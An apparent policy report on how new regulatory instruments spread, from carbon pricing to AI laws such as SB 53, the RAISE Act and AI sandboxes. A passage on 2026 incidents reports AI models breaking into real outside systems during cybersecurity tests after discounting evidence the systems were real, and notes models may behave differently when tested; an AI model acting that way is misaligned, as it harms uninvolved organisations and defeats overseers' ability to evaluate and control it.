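Carbon pricing gives researchers more years and more countries to work with. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *The International Diffusion of Policies for Climate Change Mitigation*, used data on 179 countries from 1988 to 2021 to test whether a country is more likely to adopt a carbon price once others near it have done so. They used a Cox model, a method that medical researchers often use to study how long patients survive. Here a country "survives" for as long as it has no carbon price, and the model estimates its chance of adopting one in a given year:

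*h* = *h₀*(*t*) × exp(*bX* + *cW*).

*h₀*(*t*) is the chance of adopting a carbon price in year *t* that is common to all countries. *X* is the country's own features, such as income per person and emissions per dollar of output, and *b* is their effects. *W* is the share of other countries that already have a carbon price, with larger and closer economies counting for more. If *c* is above zero, countries are more likely to adopt a carbon price when *W* is higher, either because other countries influence them or because something else produces the same pattern.

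Linsenmeier and colleagues estimated *c* at about 6.7. If countries with a tenth of the total weight have adopted, the chance is multiplied by e^0.67, or roughly doubled. The effect of a single country is smaller. Adoption by Canada raises the annual chance for the United States by 16 percent, and adoption by France raises Germany's by 17 percent, while Japan's raises Germany's by little more than 1 percent. For a country with a 1 percent annual chance, a 16 percent increase brings it to 1.16 percent, which raises the chance of adoption over ten years from 9.6 to 11.0 percent.

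The number of carbon prices was rising everywhere over the period, so they checked whether the result could be spurious by replacing the real distances between countries with random ones. They found no statistically significant effect, which they considered reassuring. But the random distances still gave an estimate of 4.4, two-thirds of the 6.7 from the real distances, with a margin of error wide enough to include both zero and 6.7. The test therefore rules out very little. The real distances also fitted the data more closely than the random ones, which is somewhat better evidence that the result is not spurious.

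Another difficulty is that a joint decision can be counted as several separate ones. Linsenmeier and colleagues dated adoption of the EU's emissions trading system to 2003 for its member countries, so the decision appears in their data as a cluster of neighbours adopting at the same time. Their model does not explain that year's adoptions well.

It is also uncertain what spread. An earlier study by Dolphin and Pollitt treated carbon taxes and emissions trading as separate policies and found no diffusion of either. When Linsenmeier and colleagues separated the two policies, their estimates of diffusion fell by about 40 percent for taxes and 75 percent for trading, and neither was statistically significant. They argue that the two belong together because governments, including the EU, often decided to price carbon before choosing how. If they are right, countries copied the aim of pricing carbon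 more than they copied cap-and-trade, and the spread of carbon pricing would be weaker evidence about how a particular instrument becomes normal.

In *Carbon pricing moves in clusters* (Climate Policy, 2019), Jakob Skovgaard and two colleagues also treat taxes and trading as one instrument, but they doubt that adoption has one explanation. They grouped 66 carbon pricing policies by the circumstances of the governments that adopted them and found five clusters: the early adopters, North American states and provinces, Chinese pilot provinces, and two later waves, one of richer governments and one of poorer ones. No common set of causes ran through all five. The Chinese provinces, for instance, acted on one decision by the central government. Some causes did recur, and economic and fiscal crises gave supporters an opening, as the budget rules did for American spectrum auctions in 1993. Economies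 with high carbon emissions tended to choose trading over taxes, as interest-group theory would predict, since a government can give free allowances to its heavy industry.

### Why governments copy one another

Linsenmeier and colleagues also measured closeness between countries by exports and by imports, and both fitted the data less well than plain distance. Among the four mechanisms of diffusion, this seems to favour learning or imitation over competition, since officials tend to know their neighbours. But the volume of trade between two countries is a poor measure of how much they compete to sell the same goods to a third.

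Drawing on studies of how market policies spread, Geoffrey Garrett, Frank Dobbin and Beth Simmons found strong support for competition and imitation as explanations. They doubted that governments learn in the way economics textbooks describe, because officials would need too much information and would find it hard to interpret. Competition mattered most where investors could connect a policy directly to their returns, as with taxes on capital. Governments were more likely to imitate when a policy's results were harder to see. The early spread of regulatory sandboxes fits this pattern well.

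Trade pressure can also spread regulation. Under the EU's carbon border charge, importers of goods such as steel pay for the carbon emitted in making them, and they pay less if the producing country already has a carbon price. A government that introduces its own price therefore keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe. *Carbon pricing beyond borders* (2026), published by the research institute Bruegel and covering 163 countries from 2014 to 2025, found that the countries whose exports were most exposed to the charge announced more carbon pricing policies after the European Commission previewed it in 2019. Each additional percentage point of exposure raised the probability of adoption by about 2 percent, though an announced policy may never take effect. The effect was concentrated in richer and upper-middle-income countries. However, the World Bank reports that every large middle-income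 economy now has a direct carbon price or plans one.

Climate law in general follows the same pattern. *Do international factors influence the passage of climate change legislation?* (2015), which covers 66 jurisdictions, reports that major economies had fewer than 40 climate laws in 1997 and almost 500 by the end of 2013. It also finds that countries were much more likely to legislate after others had passed similar laws.

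### Successes and failures against the seven factors

Cross-country studies mostly cover the second and later adopters. The only evidence on the first adopters comes from case histories, and the table below checks eleven of these against the seven factors. "Partly" marks a weak or disputed example. The table omits New Zealand's spectrum auctions, Singapore's road licences and most later adopters because there is too little evidence about who pressed for adoption.

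| Case | Breakdown | Crisis | Coalition | Pilot | Academic framing | Gains | Measurability | Years from first proposal to legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adopted** | | | | | | | | |
| Pollution allowances, US | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 22 (1968–1990) |
| Spectrum auctions, US | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 42 (1951–1993) |
| Regulatory sandbox, UK | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | No new law needed; opened after about 1 (2015–2016) |
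| Road charge, Stockholm | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 48 to the permanent charge (1959–2007) |
| Road charge, New York | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 60 (1959–2019) |
| **Not adopted** | | | | | | | | |
| Carbon trading bill, US | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | None since at least 1997 |
| Airport slot auctions, US | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | None since 1980 |
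| Personal carbon allowances, UK | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | None since at least 2006 |
| Policy Analysis Market, US | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | None since at least 2001 |
| Road charge, Hong Kong | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Dropped in 1985 |
| Road charges, Edinburgh and Manchester | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Voters refused in 2005 and 2008 |

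Academic framing does not distinguish successes from failures, since all six failures had it. Measurability is nearly as common among failures as among successes. It may still be necessary, since personal carbon allowances struggled with measurability, but most proposals that reach a serious official study seem to have it.

The successes differed most from the failures in offering gains to established players or the treasury. Four of the five successes clearly did so, compared with one of the six failures. Breakdowns and pilots were somewhat more common among the successes, but only by one or two cases. Only New York had a crisis, when the state declared an emergency over its subway. Pollution allowances were the only success with a clear advocacy coalition, and the failed carbon bill had one too.

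The carbon bill is the hardest case to reconcile with using the factors as a checklist. It failed despite having a coalition, a successful predecessor, academic support, a reliable way to count emissions and many free allowances. The sandbox had hardly any of the factors, yet it opened in about a year.

An eighth factor, whether people who expect to lose can block the proposal, might explain some of this. Airlines and Manchester's suburbs could block proposals, Stockholm's suburbs could not, and the sandbox had no obvious losers. But this factor comes from these same cases, so the fact that it fits them well doesn't test it. The Policy Analysis Market also took nothing from any industry, yet it failed.

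### The wait for legal authority

The time from proposal to adoption varies too much for an average to be useful. Singapore was charging drivers for congestion 16 years after Vickrey's testimony, whereas New York's legislature took 60 years to approve a charge based on the same argument. The delay seems to depend more on who has to agree than on the quality of the idea. Singapore's government and the British financial regulator could act without their opponents' consent, while proposals that needed approval from the US Congress were delayed for decades.

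The economist Gary Becker argued that efficient policies tend to prevail over time, and Hazlett treated the long delay of spectrum auctions as a puzzle for that view. Someone who predicted each year from 1951 that Congress would not approve auctions would have been right 42 times in a row and then wrong in 1993, so a forecast can be right in almost every year and still miss the change that matters.

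The failures can't just count as longer waits in the comparison, because nobody knows when or whether those instruments will be adopted. Survival models, like the one for carbon pricing, count the years each instrument has gone without adoption so far and don't assume an outcome. Airport slot auctions, for example, contribute 46 years.

### What the comparison means for the theories

Interest-group theory fits the table best, because organised gains are the clearest difference between the groups of cases. It is less good at explaining where proposals came from, since no industry asked for pollution trading or spectrum auctions. It also has trouble explaining Manchester, where voters rejected a congestion charge that came with a large transport package.

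Crises are rare in the table, but in Kingdon's theory of multiple streams an election can also open a window for new policy. Pollution allowances, spectrum auctions and the Stockholm charge all followed an election within a few years. The failed carbon bill did too, so such a window is at most a necessary condition for success.

The advocacy coalition framework describes the history of pollution trading well but not that of the sandbox, which had no lasting group behind it. Instrument constituencies also explain only some cases. By 2009 many economists, brokers and consultants worked on carbon trading, but their support did not save the bill. Diffusion theory explains how quickly sandboxes spread between countries, but *Choosing Not to Experiment* suggests that it is little help in predicting which of two similar countries will adopt one.

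### A worked forecast

The factors can still change a forecast, though only by a limited amount. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that one in ten unusual proposals for new instruments eventually becomes law, so the odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that a feature such as gains for established firms was present in 8 of 10 past successes and 4 of 10 past failures. The feature is twice as common among successes, so finding it in a new proposal doubles the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11, or about 18 percent.

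Counting gives the same answer. Of 100 proposals, 10 succeed and 90 fail. The feature is present in 8 of the successes and 36 of the failures, so 8 of the 44 proposals that have it succeed, or 18 percent. A proposal with the feature is still much more likely to fail than to succeed, even though most successful proposals had it. Without the feature, the chance of success falls to 2 in 56, or under 4 percent.

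Features common to nearly every proposal change the forecast much less. If all 10 successes and 9 of the 10 failures had academic support, for example, that support would raise a proposal's probability of success only from 10 to 11 percent.

Doubling the odds for each feature is valid only if the features occur independently of one another within the successes and within the failures. The seven factors don't. Free allowances, for example, gave utilities a gain and made the coalition for the acid rain bill larger, and measurable emissions made the lead pilot possible. Three independent features, each twice as common among successes, would raise the odds from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 47 percent. If the three always appear together, the second and third add nothing, and the probability stays at the 18 percent reached with the first.

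Most real cases would fall somewhere in between. Suppose a second feature is also present in 8 of every 10 successes and 4 of every 10 failures, but 7 of every 10 successes and 3 of every 10 failures have both features. Treating the features as independent would give odds of 4 to 9, or 31 percent. But among the 100 proposals, 7 successes and 27 failures have both, so the correct probability is 7 out of 34, or 21 percent. The second feature adds 3 percentage points instead of 13. To do this for seven factors, a forecaster would need to know how often each combination occurs, and eleven cases are too few to show that.

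### Few cases and hindsight

The same method is fragile when applied to the real table, where one doubtful judgement can change the result by 14 percentage points. Clear gains were present in four of five successes and one of six failures, making them 4.8 times as common among the successes. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, that would give a probability of 35 percent. But the entry for one of the failures, Hong Kong in 1985, is "Unclear". If the treasury's expected income from road charges counts as a gain there, the ratio drops to 2.4 and the probability to 21 percent.

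Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the successes about one time in fifteen. Because there are seven factors, the probability that at least one would look this promising by chance is higher.

The cases are not independent either. Four of the eleven rows concern road charges, and supporters in each city knew about earlier schemes elsewhere. The same applies to larger studies. If 50 regulators copied the British sandbox, their decisions provide much less evidence than 50 independent decisions would. This is known as Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it about comparisons between societies. Diffusion therefore makes instruments look better supported than they are and the causes of their adoption harder to find.

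Hindsight affects the coding. Most of the allowances in the 2009 carbon bill would have been free at first, and the table lists this as only a partial gain. If the Senate had passed the bill, historians would probably credit the free allowances for its passage, as they do for 1990. A fairer test would have people who don't know the outcome code each proposal from documents written beforehand, though that would be hard to arrange for famous cases.

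Some factors also become visible only late. Supporters chose free allowances while bargaining. Schmalensee and Stavins note that the government could have sold the allowances and used the money to cut other taxes, but nobody made that argument at the time. Congress likewise exempted broadcasters from auctions only when it wrote the 1993 law. A forecaster looking at either proposal five years earlier would have found no clear gain for established firms. Such gains best separate successes from failures, but they arise partly in the final negotiations, when an observer may already be able to see that a law is likely.

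The starting odds are also uncertain, because they depend on what counts as one proposal. Hazlett lists 27 failed attempts to charge for American spectrum and one that succeeded in 1993. The success rate is 1 in 28, or less than 4 percent, if each attempt is a separate proposal, but if they are all one idea, that idea succeeded. There is no list of forgotten proposals to count.

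## AI rules decided since 2023

The seven factors come from older cases, so the AI rules that governments have already accepted or rejected are a fairer test of them. Two instruments have gone from proposals to law since 2023. A company safety framework is a developer's written promise to apply particular safeguards once its models reach stated abilities. A training-compute threshold limits a rule to models trained with more than a set number of operations. At the start of 2023 neither had a legislative sponsor or a working example, so both count as strange under the earlier definition.

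### Company safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a similar document that December. In these documents, the developer lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and commits to testing new models for them. It promises to tighten security or limit a model's release if the model has one of these abilities. At first, nobody outside the company could enforce the promise. Twenty companies have since signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which are also voluntary.

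*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, compares nine sets of rules, including six state bills, the EU's code of practice and a proposal by Anthropic. Under all nine, developers write a safety plan, assess the risks, reduce them and publish the plan. CSIS says the rules are similar because the same companies, academics and campaigners worked on most of them, and doubts that the EU exported its model. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported a California bill and then helped to lead the drafting of the EU's code. These people were at work before the laws passed, as the theory of instrument constituencies requires.

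California made frameworks compulsory in September 2025, two years after the first company tried one, with a law known as SB 53. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But each company still decides what to promise, so the law's merit depends on how much companies choose to write. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with a bare framework written in general terms.

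### Training-compute thresholds

In July 2023, researchers led by Markus Anderljung suggested treating a model as potentially dangerous if it was trained with more than, for example, 10^26 operations. On 30 October, President Biden used the same figure in an executive order that required developers to report on such models. Biden could act within four months because he relied on existing powers, as the British financial regulator did with its sandbox. President Trump repealed the order just as easily on the first day of his second term, in January 2025.

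The threshold remained in use after the order ended, much as emissions trading carried on in Europe after the United States left the Kyoto Protocol. CSIS reports that it is still the reference point for most state bills and was a benchmark for the negotiators of the EU AI Act. That law, enacted in 2024, sets its own threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. Developers of models above that threshold must evaluate them, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect against cyberattack.

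A company with $2 billion in revenue that trains a model using 5 × 10^25 operations has all of these duties in Europe but none under California's law. If it uses 2 × 10^26 operations, California's law applies in full. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that used the same amount would have to publish a report on the model and disclose serious incidents, but wouldn't need a framework.

CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that three models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations by May 2026, and about fifteen more with between 10^25 and 10^26. Developers rarely publish the actual numbers. A state largely has to trust the developer's own count, whereas the EPA could read a monitor on each chimney.

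Lawmakers have also struggled to decide how to handle dangerous models below the compute threshold. The EU's AI Office can add such a model to its list directly. California officials can only recommend new definitions, which the legislature has to pass. An early version of New York's law covered small models trained on the outputs of larger ones, probably because the Chinese company DeepSeek had succeeded with such a model, but legislators dropped the clause.

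### California's veto and California's law

SB 53 was Democratic state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI law. California's legislature passed his first, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describe the main differences between the two bills.

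| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute | Over 10^26 operations, with full duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Before training | Safety plan, cybersecurity and a way to shut the model down | No duties |
| Before release | No release if the risk of catastrophe was unreasonable | Publish a report on the model |
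| Outside audits | Every year | Optional, but the developer must disclose any use of them |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the model's compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

For the cheapest model SB 1047 covered, a first violation could have cost $10 million and a later one $30 million.

Newsom (2024) objected in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that the bill used cost and compute to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Yet the law he signed exactly a year later kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test that concentrates its duties on the largest companies, so his stated objection was a poor guide to what he would accept. The dropped provisions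 were mostly those that would have cost developers money or let the state stop a release.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though it had support from campaign groups. Economic Security California Action co-sponsored both that bill and SB 53, according to the Senate analysis and a California State Senate press release. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed SB 1047. Business groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce also opposed SB 53, but Anthropic has backed state transparency bills of this kind, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*.

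Two other things changed between the bills. After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener based SB 53 on that report, which probably gave the governor the kind of political cover that Project 88 gave Democrats on acid rain. Companies also had another year to get used to writing frameworks, and SB 53's supporters argued that its demands were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". With only two bills, nobody can say how much each change contributed.

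The state senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none in May 2025, but Wiener added the transparency duties only in July, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The senate passed the final text by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

### New York follows

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it. In her memorandum, she complained of broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

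The amended version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, requires the same frameworks and reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendments lowered the fines to $1 million and $3 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. New York kept some differences from California, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new office in its financial regulator with power to write rules.

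California's law had been in force for less than three months, so New York can't have learned much from its results. New York more likely copied it to spare companies two sets of rules. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by that date, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Act has legal authority but is not yet adopted under the earlier definition.

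Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires outside audits, a provision that legislators in California and New York had dropped. CSIS concludes that modest bills based on industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. The Illinois law suggests that a state may accept stricter rules once others have enacted modest ones, though it is a single case.

### Attempts to override the states

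Some companies and the Trump administration want a single national rule to replace state AI laws, which is called preemption. In 2025 the House put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the budget bill that also renewed the FCC's authority to auction spectrum, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the other means Trump then tried. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, sought comment on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws.

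The most serious bill came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years in return for federal transparency and auditing rules. Bullock called it the best federal framework so far but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the override. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, in July, and in November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Over eighteen months, the proposed override shrank from a ban on nearly all state AI rules to a national minimum.

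Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued to stop it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on giving people notice. The lawsuits may have prompted the change, but Governor Jared Polis had also expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

### How well the factors would have predicted the outcomes

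The entries below apply the earlier definitions. "Gains" is the factor that best separated older successes from failures.

| Factor | Compute threshold in the 2023 order | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | No | No | No | No | Partly, since state laws differ |
| Crisis | No | No | No | No | No |
| Coalition | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
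| Academic framing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gains | No | No | Partly | Partly, once amended | Yes |
| Measurability | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, once amended | Not applicable |
| Outcome | Adopted, then repealed | Vetoed | Adopted | Law, not yet in force | Not adopted |
| Would gains have predicted it? | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No, so far |

SB 53 counts as a partial gain because it put little burden on the leading companies and bound rivals that had promised less. In the table, it differs from SB 1047 only in gains and measurability. An inspector can check whether a company has published a document, but not easily whether a risk is "unreasonable".

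The override is the worst miss, because an organised industry that stood to gain was behind it. The possible eighth factor, whether the losers can block a proposal, fits better. Nobody could block Biden's order before it took effect, and SB 53 left few companies with much to lose. An override has to pass the Senate, where the states have many defenders. This is the first time the factor has been tested on cases other than those that suggested it. The test is weak, because the outcomes were known before the cases were coded and the cases aren't independent, since SB 53 grew out of SB 1047 and New York copied SB 53.

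### Money, elections and polls

The AI industry is divided over regulation, and the two sides have rival political networks that use super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections.

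More than $21 million of that was spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him, and Public First spent more to support him. Bores lost, but to a rival who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of voters' views on regulation. After the primaries, the networks largely avoided close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October.

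Democrats won control of Congress in November, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) partly attributes this to anger over data centres. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Leading the Future spent more on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina than on anyone else in a competitive general election, and the candidate lost. Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races also lost, which suggests that the national swing mattered more than AI policy. Still, a legislator considering a vote for AI regulation has less reason to fear the industry's money than a year earlier.

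Polls show wide concern about AI but limited trust in either party to handle it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults in late September. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Thirty-nine percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 percent preferred the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans.

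These answers concern only the aims of regulation. People who want human control of AI may still disagree about instruments such as audits or licences, and nobody asked them to accept a trade-off. Americans were also concerned about acid rain for a decade before Congress agreed on a remedy.

### Three possible crises

Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026 comes closest to a crisis in the earlier sense. The model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and Trahan wrote that this had persuaded her to support a federal bill. In June Trump ordered a voluntary programme for testing models before release. On 12 June the government used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5, a related model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock describes this as a de facto licensing regime built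 on powers meant for other purposes. The FAA had similarly stretched its powers to auction landing slots. The announcement thus changed executive policy within two months, but Congress has not passed any legislation.

Anthropic disclosed in stages between 30 July and 9 September that its models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models. In September, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, but Trump resisted because of competition with China.

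No federal law has followed, though members of Congress have proposed bills that would let the government block dangerous models (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). New York Gov. Hochul said in September that the state could require a "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). This requirement was among the most contested parts of SB 1047, and the newer state bills had left it out. Existing law may not require companies to report break-ins of this kind. California requires companies to report a loss of control when it causes injury or major property damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

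The third event is too recent to judge. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms and describes no immediate threat to the public. The National Security Agency had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to switch to newer standards faster, and both companies have brought forward their own switch. No law has changed. The weaknesses have harmed nobody so far, so they are less likely to be treated as a crisis than a break-in with victims, although Congress could still do so when it meets in January.

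### Drafters and sponsors

Some advocates of AI regulation think most proposals fail before any of these conditions matter. They argue that researchers publish papers on what governments could do, but few write a bill, choose the agency that would run the scheme or look for a legislator to introduce it. Busy politicians usually prefer a finished proposal to a good idea they would have to work out themselves. Kingdon's account of policy windows supports this, as does the speed with which Bush's staff took up Project 88.

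The record since 2023 only partly supports the argument. SB 1047 had a drafter, a sponsor and a majority in both chambers, and it still failed. Zvi's *RTFB* describes a complete model bill by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, that includes hardware monitoring, emergency powers and criminal penalties. Congress has not passed it. A bill proposed spectrum auctions as early as 1958, but Congress did not authorize them for another 35 years.

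A missing sponsor can also appear quickly. Obernolte had looked for a Democratic partner for months before Mythos. After Trahan joined him, they took seven weeks to turn their discussion draft into a bill with four more sponsors, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The bill borrowed much of its transparency text from California's law, so the earlier drafting helped.

Another reply is that some proposals are unfinished because nobody knows what would work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared five American proposals for governing AI and found no agreement on which techniques best reduce the risks. Writing more detailed proposals would not settle that question. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments hire experts and gather information now, so that they can regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Hiring staff takes longer than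 writing a bill. New York's AI office, which will start overseeing the largest developers in January, announced its first full-time hire in September.

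## AI sandboxes and evaluators inside AI companies

Several governments already run sandboxes for AI products, modelled on Britain's financial sandbox. Two leading developers have let outside evaluators work inside their offices, much as American regulators station examiners inside large banks.

### Sandboxes for AI products

The EU AI Act requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox, its own or one shared with other countries. A developer agrees on a plan with the national authority, tests its system under supervision before selling it, and gets a report that it can use as evidence of compliance. The Act still applies during the test, but a developer that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is not fined. The developer remains liable for damage to other people.

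Governments originally had until 2 August 2026 to set up the sandboxes required by the EU AI Act. The EU has since extended the deadline to 2 August 2027, which suggests that many were not ready. Spain started first and chose 12 high-risk systems for its sandbox in 2025. Probably only a minority of the 27 member states have a sandbox running, though the number depends partly on whether it includes schemes like the French data protection authority's, which mainly advises on privacy law.

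American schemes go further by relaxing the rules themselves. Utah created an AI office in 2024 that can agree with a company to suspend or soften state rules during a test. The office also studies subjects the state may want to legislate on. Its early work on mental health chatbots contributed to a 2025 law that restricts how their operators use what people tell them. This is a clearer case of a scheme leading to a lasting rule than any in the British government's account of its financial sandbox.

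| Scheme | What a participant gains | Length of test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU member states | Protection from fines | Set in each plan | Compulsory for governments by August 2027 |
| Utah | Negotiated relief from state rules | One year for the acne pilot | Running |
| Texas | Waiver of some state laws and licences | Up to three years | Law in force since January 2026 |
| SANDBOX Act, United States | Waiver of federal rules | Two years, renewable up to ten | Proposed in September 2025, not passed |
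| AI Growth Lab, United Kingdom | Temporary changes to rules in chosen sectors | Undecided | Proposed in October 2025 |

The SANDBOX Act, a bill by Senator Ted Cruz, would let a company ask the White House science office to waive a rule. The agency responsible for the rule would have 90 days to object, and if it missed the deadline, the company could treat the waiver as approved. A busy agency would therefore let more waivers through, whereas a busy regulator in Britain admits fewer firms because it decides whom to admit.

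Britain's AI Growth Lab would cover many industries, and some of the rule changes may need new legislation because regulators can't waive every rule they enforce. Since 2024, the British medicines regulator has run a small scheme called AI Airlock that helps makers of medical AI work out what safety evidence they need.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah added three AI pilots, covering acne prescriptions, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The state already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines. The acne pilot goes further because the AI decides whether to start a treatment.

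Nolla Health, which runs the pilot, charges patients from $4.99 a month, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The pilot lasts one year and covers only treatments applied to the skin, according to Sunil (2026) in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. The AI chooses from a short list. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, review each decision afterwards for the next 400, and then check a sample every week.

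Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 200, and a physician who looks at the case always notices. The chance of at least one mistake among the first 100 patients is 39 percent (1 − 0.995^100), so the first stage would probably miss the problem. Over 500 patients, the chance rises to 92 percent. If physicians then checked ten cases a week, they would find a mistake about once every 20 weeks.

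Even if 500 cases produced no mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6 percent. This is tolerable for acne cream because the mistakes that staged oversight lets through are small and mostly reversible. The company can contact its patients, and most can stop using the cream. Staged oversight would work less well for a drug whose harm appears only after years, since every patient could have passed through all three stages before anyone fell ill.

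### Can a sandbox hold a frontier model?

A frontier model differs from the acne service in ways that undermine the sandbox method. A sandbox limits harm by limiting customers, but the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened during testing, when the models had no customers. The victims were outside organisations that had not agreed to take part. A developer also can't recall a model once someone has copied its weights, the numbers that make it work.

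Another difficulty is that a failure that happens once in a million uses will almost certainly not appear in a trial of 500, so a clean trial offers little reassurance if one such failure could be a catastrophe. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, whereas a medical condition does not change because an inspector is present.

A sandbox also has little to offer a frontier developer. Nolla Health needed relief from rules on who may prescribe medicines, but few rules yet restrict the training or release of a frontier model. In Europe the promise of no fines might attract some developers, and the European Commission has proposed an EU-level sandbox for products that developers build on their own general-purpose models. That sandbox would test the product more than the underlying model. Releasing a model to a few trusted customers first is a sensible precaution that resembles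 a sandbox, but it leaves out everything that happens inside the company before then.

### Examiners inside banks

Evaluators who work inside the company could see that earlier stage. American bank regulators have long kept teams of examiners at the largest banks all year round. By law, examiners of national banks may inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. The bank can't send them away, and it pays for them through compulsory fees that the regulator sets, so it can't cut their budget. Their findings are normally secret, but the regulator can order the bank to make changes.

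Examiners stationed inside banks have a mixed record. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on trades run from its London office, although one regulator alone had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the regulator had failed to follow up repeated breaches of the bank's own risk limits. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had seen many of the problems but hadn't forced the bank to fix them.

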